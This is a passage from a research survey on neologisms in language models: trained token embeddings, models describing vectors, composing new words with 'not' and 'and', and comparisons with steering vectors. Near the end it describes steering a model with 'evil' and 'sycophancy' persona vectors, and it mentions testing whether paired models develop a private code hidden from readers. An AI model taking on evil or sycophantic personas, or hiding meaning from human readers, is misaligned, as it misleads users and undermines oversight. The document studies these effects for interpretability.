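The first term, the entropy of the original replies, is the same for every candidate. The second measures how far the candidate's replies are from the originals. It is never negative, and it is zero when $s = s^*$, so with enough data no instruction fits better than the true one.

Their method, SALVE, named the right animal in 18 of 20 cases, compared with 7 of 20 for LARGO, an earlier method that also asks the model to describe a trained prompt. Sampling many full descriptions and keeping the best-scoring one also named 18 correctly, so the scoring matters more than the sentence-by-sentence search. With the recovered text as its instruction, the model named the animal as its favourite 88% of the time, compared with 98% with the original instruction and 5% by default. Other programs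 searched directly for text that fits the data, and none named an animal, though one reached a loss of 0.452, close to SALVE's 0.437, with gibberish.

This is much better evidence that a model can describe the content of a trained vector in words. The same scoring would suit neologisms because it needs only the training examples, not a correct description. It would also penalise the wrong-answer description above, since a model that predicts random characters gives a low probability to a fluent wrong answer. But the guarantee holds only when some English instruction produced the data. For a concept with no English expression, the search would return the best available approximation, which would probably read just as fluently.

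### Training a model to describe vectors

Instead of hoping that a model can describe a vector, researchers can train it to do so, as Kongsomjit and colleagues did for soft prompts. Others have done the same for the features and activations inside models. The set-up is close to that of a neologism, because most of these methods insert the vector at the input, where a word's embedding would go.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to describe feature directions from the original model, using existing English labels. Another model judged how well its descriptions of directions it hadn't seen matched their labels, giving an average score of 76 out of 100. Copying the label of the most similar training feature scored 58.5, and a copy of Llama without this training scored 40. The trained model needed only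 0.8% of the training data to equal the label-copying method.

Li and colleagues also asked whether a model describes itself better than another model could, which they call privileged access. Qwen3-8B, after the same training on Llama's features, scored 70. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 64, or 74 when they first aligned its activations with those of the small model. But the slightly older Llama 3 8B scored 77, as well as the target model. Having similar activations seems to help, so "access" here has more to do with that similarity than with introspection.

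In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (August 2026) used the Gemma 3 family. They added a feature's direction to the activations at one layer while the model read a fixed request for an explanation, and they trained only the layers above that point. They then measured the share of unseen features for which a judge thought the new description agreed with the existing label. The best version, built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma with 48,000 training pairs, reached 52.3% on ordinary features, 56.1% on features with better-supported labels, and 80.5% on well-labelled features from the start of the list, which the autoencoder's training favours. The same model scored between 1.2% and 2.5% before any training. With the 4-billion-parameter Gemma, the size Hewitt and colleagues used, the best score on ordinary features was 37.6%.

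The near-zero starting point is surprising, given how readily Gemma described its neologisms. The difference may arise because neologisms, unlike feature directions, are trained from the start to work as words in sentences.

Meng and colleagues point out that a description can match its label and still be wrong, because the labels are themselves guesses from examples. For one feature, the label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and their model wrote "forever". The feature responds most strongly to the word *forever* wherever it appears, so the model's answer was better than the label. Such cases suggest that the training labels limit what these models can learn to describe.

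Natural language autoencoders avoid the labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model at Anthropic. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ and writes a description. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original vector. Training rewards the pair for a small error:

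$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \text{AR}(\text{AV}(h)) \rVert^2\right]$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. The team reports the fraction of the variance in the activations that the round trip preserves, where 0 means no better than guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect. After a warm-up in which the two models learned from Claude's summaries of text, it stood at 0.3 to 0.4. After the main training it reached 0.6 to 0.8.

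This is like plug-in evaluation with a far more demanding score, since the description has to recover a whole vector rather than just an answer's length. The two models might develop a private code, in which the text means something different to them than to a human reader. To test for this, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse.

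The descriptions also contain many false claims. For example, the verbalizer might name a specific historical source when the text is only about the same dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. They advise readers to trust general themes over details, and claims that recur at several neighbouring positions over claims that appear once. Used that way, the descriptions were informative. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, the descriptions mentioned a user whose first language was "really" Russian. The team then found faulty training examples that paired English translations of prompts with replies in the original language.

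By October 2026 Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, had tested whether these descriptions follow the vector or drift toward related ideas. They added and subtracted activations, as in the familiar analogy where *king* minus *man* plus *woman* gives something near *queen*. At the position of the word, the descriptions named the expected answer 80% to 87% of the time across four models, and almost never named the subtracted word. They also ran a comparison missing from the work on neologisms, describing one of the input words alone and keeping only the analogies in which descriptions of that word never named the answer. The combined vector still produced the answer in 77% to 82% of descriptions.

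These autoencoders could offer another way to check what a neologism means. Researchers could have the verbalizer describe the activation at the new word's position, compare that description with the model's own account, and then repeat the comparison with the starting word in its place. They would first have to train the new words on the 12- or 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, which have ready-made autoencoders.

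## Combining new words with each other and with ordinary language

A model can describe its new word badly and still respond to it as the researchers intended. That response doesn't show whether the new word combines with the words around it, as an ordinary word does, or only triggers a fixed behavior. In "Give me a ~short answer", for example, the new vector might make replies brief regardless of the rest of the sentence, and it would still close the whole gap between the model's usual replies and the intended ones.

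Someone who knows the word *short* can understand it in new sentences and combinations, such as *not short*, *very short*, or a request for something short and funny. They can also judge whether an answer is short and use the word themselves. Researchers have tested language models on versions of all these abilities using neologisms, with mixed results.

### New sentences and the word "not"

Hewitt and colleagues also tested requests with "not" and requests for two new words when they compared training on one phrasing with training on varied ones. The varied training included some phrasings with "not", for which they swapped the chosen and rejected replies so that the model learned to imitate its ordinary answer. The table gives averages over the same five words as before, and the last column shows results with the penalty on long vectors added.

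| Request | One phrasing | Varied and negated phrasings | Varied phrasings plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original training sentence | 101% | 94% | 106% |
| Reworded | 75% | 96% | 105% |
| With "not" | 76% | 89% | 91% |
| Two new words | 52% | 76% | 54% |
| Two new words, one negated | 80% | 76% | 89% |
| Average | 77% | 86% | 89% |

The words with basic training worked fairly well with "not", which had never appeared next to them. They scored 76% on negated requests, where the score is 100% minus the gap closure, so requests like "Give me a not ~flattery answer" closed 24% of the gap. Without "not", the same words closed between 75% and 101%. If each word simply triggered its concept wherever it appeared, the gap closure would have been about the same with and without "not".

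Under this scoring method, a word with no effect gets a perfect score on negated requests. When a request negates one new word and asks for another, a model that ignored both words would score 50%, assuming the score averages the two parts, and so would a model that followed both words but ignored the "not". The scores in the fifth row are therefore less impressive than they look. The 89% for "not" after varied training is also partly due to practice, since the training set included both negated test phrasings.

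*Concept Tokens* tests negation differently, with words that are learned from definitions and don't appear in any instruction until the experiment. One token stood for *hallucinations*, the confident false answers that language models sometimes give. On 1,000 trivia questions, Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated 28.7% of the time with no instruction about the token, 31.2% with a standing instruction to generate it and 21.9% with a standing instruction not to.

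The word therefore has a direction, but the improvement came mostly from the model refusing to answer more often. Abstentions rose from 46.2% to 60.5%, and the share of attempted answers that were correct fell slightly, from 46.7% to 44.6%. The ordinary English word *hallucinations* had the same effect and drawback. This is disappointing for anyone who wants fewer false answers, but the similarity is fairly good evidence that the token behaves like the word it replaced.

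Park and colleagues asked Mistral to explain natural language processing in a ~kidmode way, a not ~kidmode way and an anti-~kidmode way. The first answer said that computers can work with words "just like a person does". The second was a textbook definition, and the third went on to discuss speech synthesis and named entity recognition. Park and colleagues conclude that the word marks a position on a scale. They may be right, but they show only one question and give no scores. The rejected replies in training were highly technical, like the third answer, so the vector was trained on a contrast between these two extremes.

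### Two new words at once

The basic training scored worst, at 52%, on requests with two new words. This average doesn't show whether both words worked at half strength or one took over while the other did nothing. Some pairs are also hard to satisfy together. For example, a reply that refuses to answer can hardly also give a wrong answer.

Varied training, which included at least two phrasings that joined the new word to an ordinary one, such as "both natural and ~c", raised the score to 76%. Adding the norm penalty then brought it back down to 54%. The overall average does not reflect this loss. It still rises from 86% to 89%, partly because two scores are above 100%, and counting those as 100% makes it 87%. The penalty is probably best left out when the new words need to combine with others.

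Park and colleagues had a worse result with ~short and ~kidmode, which they had trained separately. Using both words together cut gap closure for ~kidmode from 69.2% to 23.4%, and for ~short from 95.5% to 84.5%. The answers also had a lower average rating for accuracy and relevance than those from any other method they tried. One cause may be that the training examples gave each word a more specific meaning than its name suggests. A sample training reply for ~short mentions neural stem cells and glial cells, so the word may have come to mean brief prose for adults.

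Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, looked for what was missing between the words. They trained one vector for each of 15 behaviours that a program can check, such as answering in French, in capitals or in 10 to 50 words. Each vector had to make the frozen model predict what it would have predicted with an English instruction in its place:

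$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(y \mid x, I_b) \,\|\, P(y \mid x, e_b)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a question, $y$ is a reply, $I_b$ is the English instruction for behaviour $b$, and $e_b$ is the new vector for that behaviour. After training these vectors, the team froze them and trained one more on pairs of behaviours, to go between the two and mean "and". The table shows how often Qwen3-8B satisfied every behaviour in a request, for combinations that included something left out of the training for "and".

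| How the request combined the behaviours | Two behaviours | Three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| New tokens side by side | 62.1% | 33.2% |
| New tokens joined by the ordinary word "and" | 66.4% | 47.1% |
| New tokens joined by the trained "and" | 76.9% | 59.5% |
| English instructions | 71.8% | 54.0% |
| Trained "and" plus English instructions | 76.3% | 62.9% |

Joining the new tokens with the ordinary "and" helps, so English grammar applies to them to some extent. A conjunction trained for the purpose helps more, but ordinary words wouldn't need one. Order also affects the results more than it should. "In French and in capitals" means the same as "in capitals and in French", but with three tokens side by side, the best and worst orders differed by 55.8 percentage points on average. The difference was 40.7 points with the ordinary "and", 25.5 with the trained conjunction, and 18.1 with English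 instructions.

The advantage of the trained tokens over English also depends on the model. Gemma 3 4B showed both behaviours 37.4% of the time with the trained tokens, 39.9% with English instructions, and 49.5% with the tokens and instructions together.

### Three words trained together

Another way to get words to combine is to train them on combinations from the start. Hewitt and colleagues did this with three words for competing properties. One means shorter answers, and another means answers with more digits. The third, "likely", means answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer, by at least 0.03 nats per byte of text on average (about 3% per byte). No one has a plain description of what such answers share, so "likely" is the closest thing in their experiments to a machine concept.

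Gemini rewrote its own answers to LIMA questions to be shorter or more numerical, and the team sampled it many times to find likely answers. They then checked whether each answer was short, numerical or likely. A short answer that was also likely became an example for a request that used both words. This gave 289 examples for short and likely, and 78 for numerical and likely. Training on "likely" went slowly, so the team gave ten times the weight to examples that used only that word.

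The comparison method put five training examples in the prompt. The score for a request is the harmonic mean of the success rates on the $n$ concepts it asks for:

$$H = \frac{n}{\frac{1}{s_1} + \cdots + \frac{1}{s_n}}$$

This mean is low if any one of the rates is low. The last three columns show how often answers prompted with the new words met each criterion, whether or not the request asked for it.

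| Words in the request | Score, examples in prompt | Score, new words | Short | Numerical | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.922 | 0.736 | 74% | 33% | 72% |
| Numerical | 0.977 | 0.969 | 5% | 97% | 10% |
| Likely | 0.281 | 0.667 | 63% | 29% | 67% |
| Short, numerical | 0.570 | 0.548 | 40% | 89% | 55% |
| Short, likely | 0.699 | 0.697 | 66% | 15% | 74% |
| Numerical, likely | 0.195 | 0.370 | 4% | 77% | 24% |
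| All three | 0.387 | 0.482 | 39% | 47% | 67% |

The new words won clearly on three requests, all involving "likely". For plain shortness, five examples in the prompt did much better.

It's less clear what meaning the model learned for the word "likely". Asking for a short answer produced likely answers more often than asking for a likely one did, and the likely answers were usually short. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the word can't simply mean "short", because only 4% of answers were short when they asked for numerical and likely ones. A better argument is that adding "likely" to a request for numerical answers raised the share of likely answers from 10% to 24% without making answers shorter. Some of that gain may still come from the answers containing fewer digits, since the share of numerical answers fell from 97% to 77%.

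The scores also don't show how many answers met all three criteria at once. With rates of 39%, 47% and 67%, the share of answers that were short, numerical and likely could be anywhere from 0% to 39%.

### Recognising the word and producing it

All these experiments test the new word by putting it in a request and examining the reply. Knowing a word also involves recognising what it applies to, and Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, found that the usual training teaches this poorly. They trained words for undesirable behaviours, such as giving reckless advice about extreme sports, then asked the models whether an answer contained ~c, or which of two answers contained more of it. Words trained only with "Give me a ~c answer" failed in 11 of the 12 combinations of settings they tried on two small Qwen models.

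Training on such questions directly worked for every model and concept in that pilot, apart from one run that narrowly missed the bar. This success is partly due to rehearsal, because the test questions resembled the training questions, though the answers to judge were new. Still, the result suggests that a word can trigger a behaviour well without being much use for identifying it.

A model can't produce the neologisms of Hewitt and colleagues because those words have no row in the matrix that scores possible output tokens. Africa and Holmes added such a row and trained it along with the embedding, so that the model could respond to "Name the distinctive behavior" with the new word. Naming was the hardest task. In larger models of 27 to 32 billion parameters, recognition and comparison accuracy was 93% to 100% for all words except those for harassment. Naming accuracy for the sports and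 finance words was 69% to 100% in Qwen and OLMo but only 44% to 65% in Gemma.

A model can also recognize a concept without being able to define the new word for it. Gemma could tell reckless sports advice from safe advice almost every time, but when Africa and Holmes collected 90 one-word definitions of the word from it, the most common were *understand* (30) and *lied* (19). Qwen came closer, with a few answers like *risky* and *careless*, though most of its answers were other words. A researcher who relied on the model's definition would have dismissed a word that the model could apply well.

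Grammatical use is another sign that a new token works as a word. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) trained a singular token, *wug*, and a plural one, *wugs*, in a 2-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. The model then wrote *wug* after "one small" and *wugs* after "two small" without any special prompting. After "Then I drew four more" it used neither token and ended the sentence, which is also grammatical. These are a handful of selected examples from the best training run, but they show a model using new tokens productively in its own sentences.

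### Words for skills

Berthon and colleagues ask more of a neologism than a style of answer. Their paper, presented at ICML in 2026, defines a skill neologism for a skill $S$ as a set of $l$ vectors $\theta_S$ that minimises the loss on examples that need that skill:

$$\theta_S^* = \arg\min_{\theta_S} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{D}(S, \Sigma)}\big[\mathcal{L}(t; \theta_S)\big]$$

$\Sigma$ is the set of skills that the frozen model already has. Every example $t$ in the dataset $\mathcal{D}(S, \Sigma)$ requires $S$, usually mixed with a few skills from $\Sigma$. The mixing is meant to keep the vectors from fitting only one task, much as varied phrasings keep a word from fitting only one sentence.

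To show that ordinary words can already stand for procedures, Berthon and colleagues tested four open models on two operations on strings of three bits. XOR gives a 1 wherever two bits differ, so 101 and 011 give 110, and XNOR gives a 1 wherever they match. Each prompt had three worked examples. Adding the name "XOR" improved accuracy far more than adding a description of the rule, whereas neither the name nor the description helped with XNOR. "XOR" is about 15 times as common as "XNOR" in recent text, which fits their view that a word comes to stand for a procedure through the contexts it appears in. But they compared only two words, and XNOR may just have been harder for these models.

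Their main experiment used a small Qwen model that they had taught seven operations on strings of digits, such as sorting them or adding 1 to each. They then froze the model and trained two new words, each made of 20 vectors. SHIFT moves every digit one place to the right and the last to the front, turning 472 into 247. INV-POL writes 0 for odd digits and 1 for even ones, turning 472 into 101. In each training run they left out one of the seven operations, then tested whether the new word worked with it.

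Accuracy on these unfamiliar two-step problems averaged 85% for INV-POL and 72% for SHIFT. Low-rank adaptation and an ordinary soft prompt of 20 vectors matched the neologisms on the training combinations but did worse on the unfamiliar ones. The soft prompt had as many trained numbers as the neologism, so its lower accuracy came from where its vectors were placed in the text. Variety in the training data mattered here too, since INV-POL's accuracy fell to 36% when the data contained it only on its own.

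However, INV-POL may not be a new skill, because the vectors may be triggering two operations the model already had. Adding 1 to a digit switches it between odd and even, so the model could get the same answer by adding 1 and then marking the odd digits. For example, 472 becomes 583 and then 101. SHIFT has no such shortcut for strings longer than two digits.

Berthon and colleagues then put the two separately trained words in one problem, and this worked better than giving the model 10 to 100 worked examples of each operation. The result is encouraging, but the model didn't have to keep track of which operation came first. SHIFT moves digits and INV-POL rewrites them one at a time, so the answer is the same in either order.

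They repeated the test in English with Skill-Mix, a benchmark that asks a model to write a short text displaying certain skills. Llama 3.2 3B was bad at two of them, *modus ponens* (if A then B; A; therefore B) and the *statistical syllogism* (most As are B; this is an A; so it's probably B). After training on 300 examples for each skill, with new words in place of the skills' names, the model could use both in one text, though it had not trained on the two together. The test had only 50 requests, and each still included a definition and an example of both skills, so the vectors supplemented the English descriptions.

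Radevski and colleagues merged separately trained adapters and got both behaviours 81.5% of the time on easier pairs and 44.8% on harder ones. Their tokens did better, but the results show that Berthon and colleagues' claim that such adapters can't be combined without retraining is too strong.

A follow-up, *Reasoning with Neologisms* by Berthon and van der Schaar, compared neologism learning with fine-tuning on reasoning skills for manipulating strings of text. Fine-tuning made the model forget skills it had, while learning new words didn't, as expected when the model is frozen. Fine-tuned skills still combined better with the old ones, though the gap shrank in larger models. New-word vectors trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding correct answers) combined with existing abilities as well as skills built into the model's own parameters did. Berthon and van der Schaar also measured how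 often at least one of several attempts succeeded, and concluded that the model had gained an ability and wasn't just choosing better among answers it could already give.

A skill neologism has 20 vectors, or 17,920 trained numbers, which makes it closer to a soft prompt placed in the middle of a sentence than to a word, although Berthon and colleagues call it a new word in their summary for lay readers. Ordinary words can also span several tokens, as *Trägheit* does with three, but those tokens appear in other words too, whereas SHIFT's individual vectors can't be reused elsewhere. Berthon and colleagues tried lengths from one vector to 200 and chose 20 as a compromise. Neologisms needed at least five vectors to learn the digit operations almost perfectly. Accuracy with the left-out operation rose until about 20 vectors and then fell, probably because longer neologisms could memorise the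 particular combinations in their training data.

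## New words compared with steering vectors

A neologism affects a model only when a user writes it into a prompt. A steering vector is instead added directly to the model's activations while the model generates a reply, to push the reply toward a concept. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* calls fine-tuning and steering "really the same family of things" and counts neologism learning among them. This grouping makes some sense, since a neologism and a steering vector for the same model are both lists of numbers of the same length, and neither changes the model's parameters. But they differ in how people make them and in how they fail.

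### Subtracting one average from another

The usual recipe starts with two sets of texts, one that shows the concept and one that doesn't. A program runs both through the model, records the activations at a chosen layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h$$

$H^+$ holds the activations from texts with the concept and $H^-$ those from texts without it. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and averaged (3, 1) for flattering replies and (1, 1) for plain ones. Then $w$ is (2, 0), and the second number drops out because it doesn't differ between the sets. To steer, the program replaces each activation at that layer with

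$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha = 1.5$, an activation of (1, 1) becomes (4, 1), and every later layer works with the changed value.

The formula doesn't give the right layer or strength, so people find them by trial. In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) tested settings on held-out sentences and chose layer 11 with $\alpha = 1.7$ for Llama 3.1 8B, and layer 8 with $\alpha = 1.3$ for Qwen 2.5 7B.

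| | Neologism | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| Where it acts | At the input, before the first layer | At a chosen layer inside the model |
| At which positions | Only where the user writes the word | Usually at every position |
| How people make it | Gradient descent through the frozen model | Averaging and subtraction |
| Setting the strength | Words like "very" or "extremely" | The number $\alpha$ |
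| Reversing it | "Not" in the prompt | A negative $\alpha$ |
| Finding out what it means | Ask the model | Read the output, or train another model to describe the vector |

Steering vectors take less computation and data to make than neologisms. The model only has to process each text once, without working backwards through the layers, and a benchmark described below used 144 examples per concept, compared with 2,100 for each of Gemma's seven neologisms. Finding a good steering strength offsets some of this saving, because it requires generating and grading replies at various strengths.

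A user needs more access to apply a steering vector than to use a trained neologism. Creating either one requires an open model or help from the company that runs the model. After that, anyone who can type a prompt could use the neologism, but applying a steering vector requires a program that alters the model's activations during every reply.

Steering has the advantage of adjustable strength, which a neologism lacks. Asking Gemma for "extremely" good answers, in its own sense of good, changed its grades only modestly. The ability to reverse a vector is a less clear advantage. Subtracting a vector for brevity pushes the model toward long answers, while someone who asks for an answer that is "not short" might be happy with one of ordinary length. A neologism can in principle express that difference, though in practice models followed "not" imperfectly.

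### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning. It covers two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each layer has 500 concepts, taken from the English labels of sparse autoencoder features. GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 replies containing each concept, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary replies for contrast.

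Each method then had to bring the concept into the model's answers to ten unrelated instructions. A language model judge scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it incorporated the concept, how fluent it was, and how well it responded to the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives 0. A method therefore can't score well by repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" regardless of the question. For the steering methods, the team tried 14 strengths per concept, chose the best using half of the instructions, and reported the score on the other half.

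| Method | Average score (0–2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting, with a prompt written by a language model | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that trains a small correction to activations) | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model and 20 concepts only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

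Prompting clearly performed best, and its lead grew with the larger model, where it scored about 1.07. Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, was the only steering method to come near the fine-tuned models. Raising the strength made every method worse at following the instruction, which limits how useful it is to adjust it.

The plain difference in means did much better at a separate task, detecting whether a text contains a concept. Its score, which measures how often a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, was 0.942. This was slightly ahead of asking a language model (0.929) and well ahead of sparse autoencoder features (0.695). So a direction can be good for recognising a concept but poor for producing it. Steering got slightly worse when Wu and colleagues chose autoencoder features by how well they detected a concept.

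The autoencoders' low ranking on the benchmark is disputed. Wu and colleagues attributed part of it to the feature labels, which tend to describe single words and miss broader ideas. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used supervised examples to help select and label features, and came close to LoRA's score on the same benchmark. That is a big improvement, but LoRA scored well below prompting.

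### Neologisms on the same scale

Hewitt and colleagues trained neologisms for five AxBench concepts and graded them with the benchmark's three scores. The table compares the neologisms with the English prompts used to produce the training examples, and with Gemma's answers when the concept wasn't mentioned.

| Concept | Neologism | English prompt | No mention of the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streams and related words | 1.91 | 1.89 | 0.01 |
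| Islands and related words | 1.89 | 1.92 | 0.40 |
| Images and related words | 1.82 | 1.81 | 0.00 |
| Forms of the word "write" | 1.78 | 1.76 | 0.00 |
| Payments and related words | 1.54 | 1.72 | 0.12 |

These scores are high, and fluency was at least 1.97 out of 2 for every word. The payments word did worst, with a perfect 2.00 for the concept but 1.56 for responding to the request, probably because some answers discussed payments without addressing the question.

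The neologism scores of 1.54–1.91 can't be compared directly with the 0.239 for difference in means, so they don't show that neologisms are seven times better. Hewitt and colleagues used a newer model (Gemma-3-4B-IT), five concepts instead of 500 per layer, different test instructions, more training examples, and a different judge (Gemini 2.5 Pro). These changes also affected the scores for prompting, which was tested in both evaluations and averaged 1.82 here but 0.894 in the original benchmark.

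Comparing each method with prompting in its own experiment is a little better. Neologisms reached 98% of the prompting score, ReFT-r1 61% and difference in means 27%. That favours neologisms, but a test on which prompting scores close to the maximum may be easy enough for several methods to do well.

Direct comparisons have appeared since. The closest is by Radevski and colleagues, who trained the tokens for behaviours like "in French" described in the previous section. They also built steering vectors for the same behaviours from matched pairs of texts and applied two at once to Qwen3-8B. On the pairs of behaviours used to train their "and" token, the model showed both behaviours 1.6% of the time with steering vectors and 90.9% with the tokens. The steering vectors did even worse on unfamiliar pairs. A judge rated the quality of the steered answers at 1.1 out of 5, against 4.9 with the tokens.

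The result is so one-sided that it suggests the steered text was broken. The behaviours also suit tokens better than steering vectors. To follow an instruction to write 10 to 50 words, the model must stop at the right moment, and a constant push in one direction has no obvious way to make it do that. Radevski and colleagues also report no steering results for single behaviours, so their results mostly show that these vectors can't be combined, not that one word works better than one vector.

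### Why steering vectors fail

Steering can also fail with a single vector. Even when a vector works on average, its effect on a given prompt may be negligible or the opposite of the intended one. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), which went online in February 2026, investigates why the same method works for some behaviours and not others. Braun used 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Earlier researchers had found that steering Llama 2 7B Chat worked unevenly on these sets.

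The thesis looks at the individual pairs behind the average. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the activations for the $i$-th pair of answers, one showing the behaviour and one not. The steering vector $w$ is the mean of these differences, and the agreement of a pair with that mean is the cosine

$$\cos(d_i, w) = \frac{d_i \cdot w}{\lVert d_i \rVert \, \lVert w \rVert}$$

If two differences have the same length and direction, each has a cosine of 1 with their average. If they are at right angles, each cosine is about 0.71, and if they point in opposite directions, the average is zero and can't be used for steering. Braun found that steering was more reliable for behaviours whose pairs had differences pointing in more similar directions, and also when activations with and without the behaviour were well separated along $w$.

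Changing the training prompts didn't help much. Seven types of prompt produced vectors that pointed in noticeably different directions but performed about equally well and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. Success therefore seems to depend more on the behaviour than on the wording of the examples. Braun suggests that a model may not represent some behaviours along a straight line, in which case no single vector can approximate them well. The thesis tested only two-choice questions on one older model, so these results may not carry over to long answers.

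If one direction is too few, an obvious remedy is to keep several. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, replaced the vector with a conceptor, a matrix that keeps the directions in which activations for a concept are strong and dampens the rest. If $\sigma_j$ is the strength of the activations along direction $j$, the conceptor multiplies that direction by

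$$\gamma_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_j + a^{-2}}$$

where $a$ is a setting called the aperture. At $a = 10$, a direction of strength 1 keeps 99% of its value and a direction of strength 0.001 keeps 9%.

Each conceptor came from 100 pairs of sentences on opposite sides of a concept, such as positive and negative sentiment. For sentiment in the Gemma models, the ten strongest directions from both sides together contained at least 95% of the usual steering vector, while those from one side alone contained about 10%. Across tests of sentiment, political leaning and depression, 13% of outputs from conceptors were degenerate, compared with 58% for methods that add a vector.

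Conceptors also have "not" and "and" operations. "Not" replaces each $\gamma_j$ with $1 - \gamma_j$. "And" keeps only the directions that two concepts share, so it needs concepts that overlap. It was informative for views on abortion and on LGBTQ rights, which had an overlap of about 0.50, but political leaning and sentiment, at 0.19, overlap too little. In English, "and" can easily join concepts that share little, as in a request for something political and cheerful.

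Wang and colleagues work on the other weak point, the texts being subtracted. If the two sets differ in length, grammar or answer format as well as in the concept, the vector will contain those differences too. To reduce them, they have the model guess words from clues. To steer from *treasury* to *bank*, one set has clues such as "money, finance, teller, account" and the other has "money, finance, bonds, reserve", so the shared clues cancel out. GPT-4o wrote 500 pairs of clue lists for each pair of words, and four filters cut them to about 130.

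On Llama 3.1 8B, these vectors scored 1.28 out of 2 at producing the target word in sentences that already suggested it, 0.66 in sentences that suggested the other word, and 0.18 in unrelated sentences, where a low score is good. Wang and colleagues also built a vector from the two words' input embeddings and added it at the same middle layer. It scored only 0.43 on the first kind of sentence and damaged the text far more. An embedding apparently doesn't work as a steering vector without adjustment, so a neologism's embedding can't be expected to work as one either.

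### An "evil" vector that the model described as dread

A 2026 experiment posted on an online forum used a neologism to find out what a steering vector contains. The work is informal and covers one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but it is the most direct use so far of a new word to inspect another tool.

The experimenters followed the method in Anthropic's *Persona vectors*, which starts from the name and description of a personality trait. A program generates prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite, and the vector is the difference between the model's activations in the two cases. Anthropic checked such vectors by steering with them. An "evil" vector made the model talk about unethical acts, and a "sycophancy" vector made it flatter the user.

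The experimenters' own "evil" vector, taken at layer 20, passed the same check. Replies steered with it got an average of 92.9 out of 100 for evil from GPT-4.1-mini. It also worked as a detector. They fed replies to an unmodified copy of the model and measured how far the activations pointed along the vector, which is called the projection:

$$p = \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Evil replies had much higher projections than normal ones. But when the model was asked to describe itself during steering, its answers were somewhat incoherent.

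So they trained two neologisms instead, one on the evil replies that the prompts had produced before any steering, and the other on replies written under the steering vector. The first came to mean evil, as expected. The second produced gloomier text. When they questioned the model about this word in many ways and had another model summarise the answers, the summary mainly described masochistic existential dread, with evil as a minor part.

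They then tested the description by asking the model, with no vector and no neologism, for replies that were "dreadful but not evil". One reply, to a request for advice on becoming powerful, described power as "a grim mirage, an ephemeral phantom". Such replies scored only 18.7 for evil, yet their projections on the "evil" vector were comparable to those of the steered replies.

Replies written with the dread-flavoured word scored a surprisingly high 80.2 for evil, and their projections were more than two standard deviations higher than those of the steered replies. In this second direct comparison, neologisms again did better than steering, generally giving a better combination of trait score and coherence across different strengths. The pattern held over several random starting conditions. To test whether the steered replies alone explained this advantage, the experimenters built a new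 steering vector from them, but it behaved much like the old one and produced less coherent replies.

Results for the other two traits were weaker. The model described a "sycophancy" word as warmth, and replies that were "warm but not sycophantic" scored 55.4 for sycophancy, down from 89.1. It described the "hallucination" word as mysticism. The hallucination score didn't fall much, partly because the judge penalised replies that corrected a false claim and then played along with it, such as one that imagined John F. Kennedy meeting aliens.

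The experimenters concluded that "evil" is better explained as a dread vector that brings out evil when the model expresses it freely. Commenters on the post were less sure. One objected that the evil replies behind the original vector read like melodrama, whereas real villains mostly talk like everyone else. The commenter suggested that the model may have been imitating a "drama geek play-acting a villain", in which case the vector captured the acting along with the evil. The same objection applies to sycophancy, because people who flatter to avoid conflict often are being warm. *Warmth* may therefore accurately describe what the researchers had labelled too negatively. The model's synonyms for that word included *crush*, *smitten* and *head-over-heels*.

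Another commenter thought the results showed mainly how much unintended meaning steering vectors carry and how hard it is to train a neologism that the model describes faithfully. They also asked how strange the data might look in the dimensions that a projection ignores.

That last question matters because a projection is a single number, and different mixtures can produce the same one. Suppose the vector were an equal mixture of two perpendicular directions, one for evil and one for gloom. A reply with one unit of each would have a projection of $\sqrt{2}$, and so would a reply with two units of gloom and no evil.

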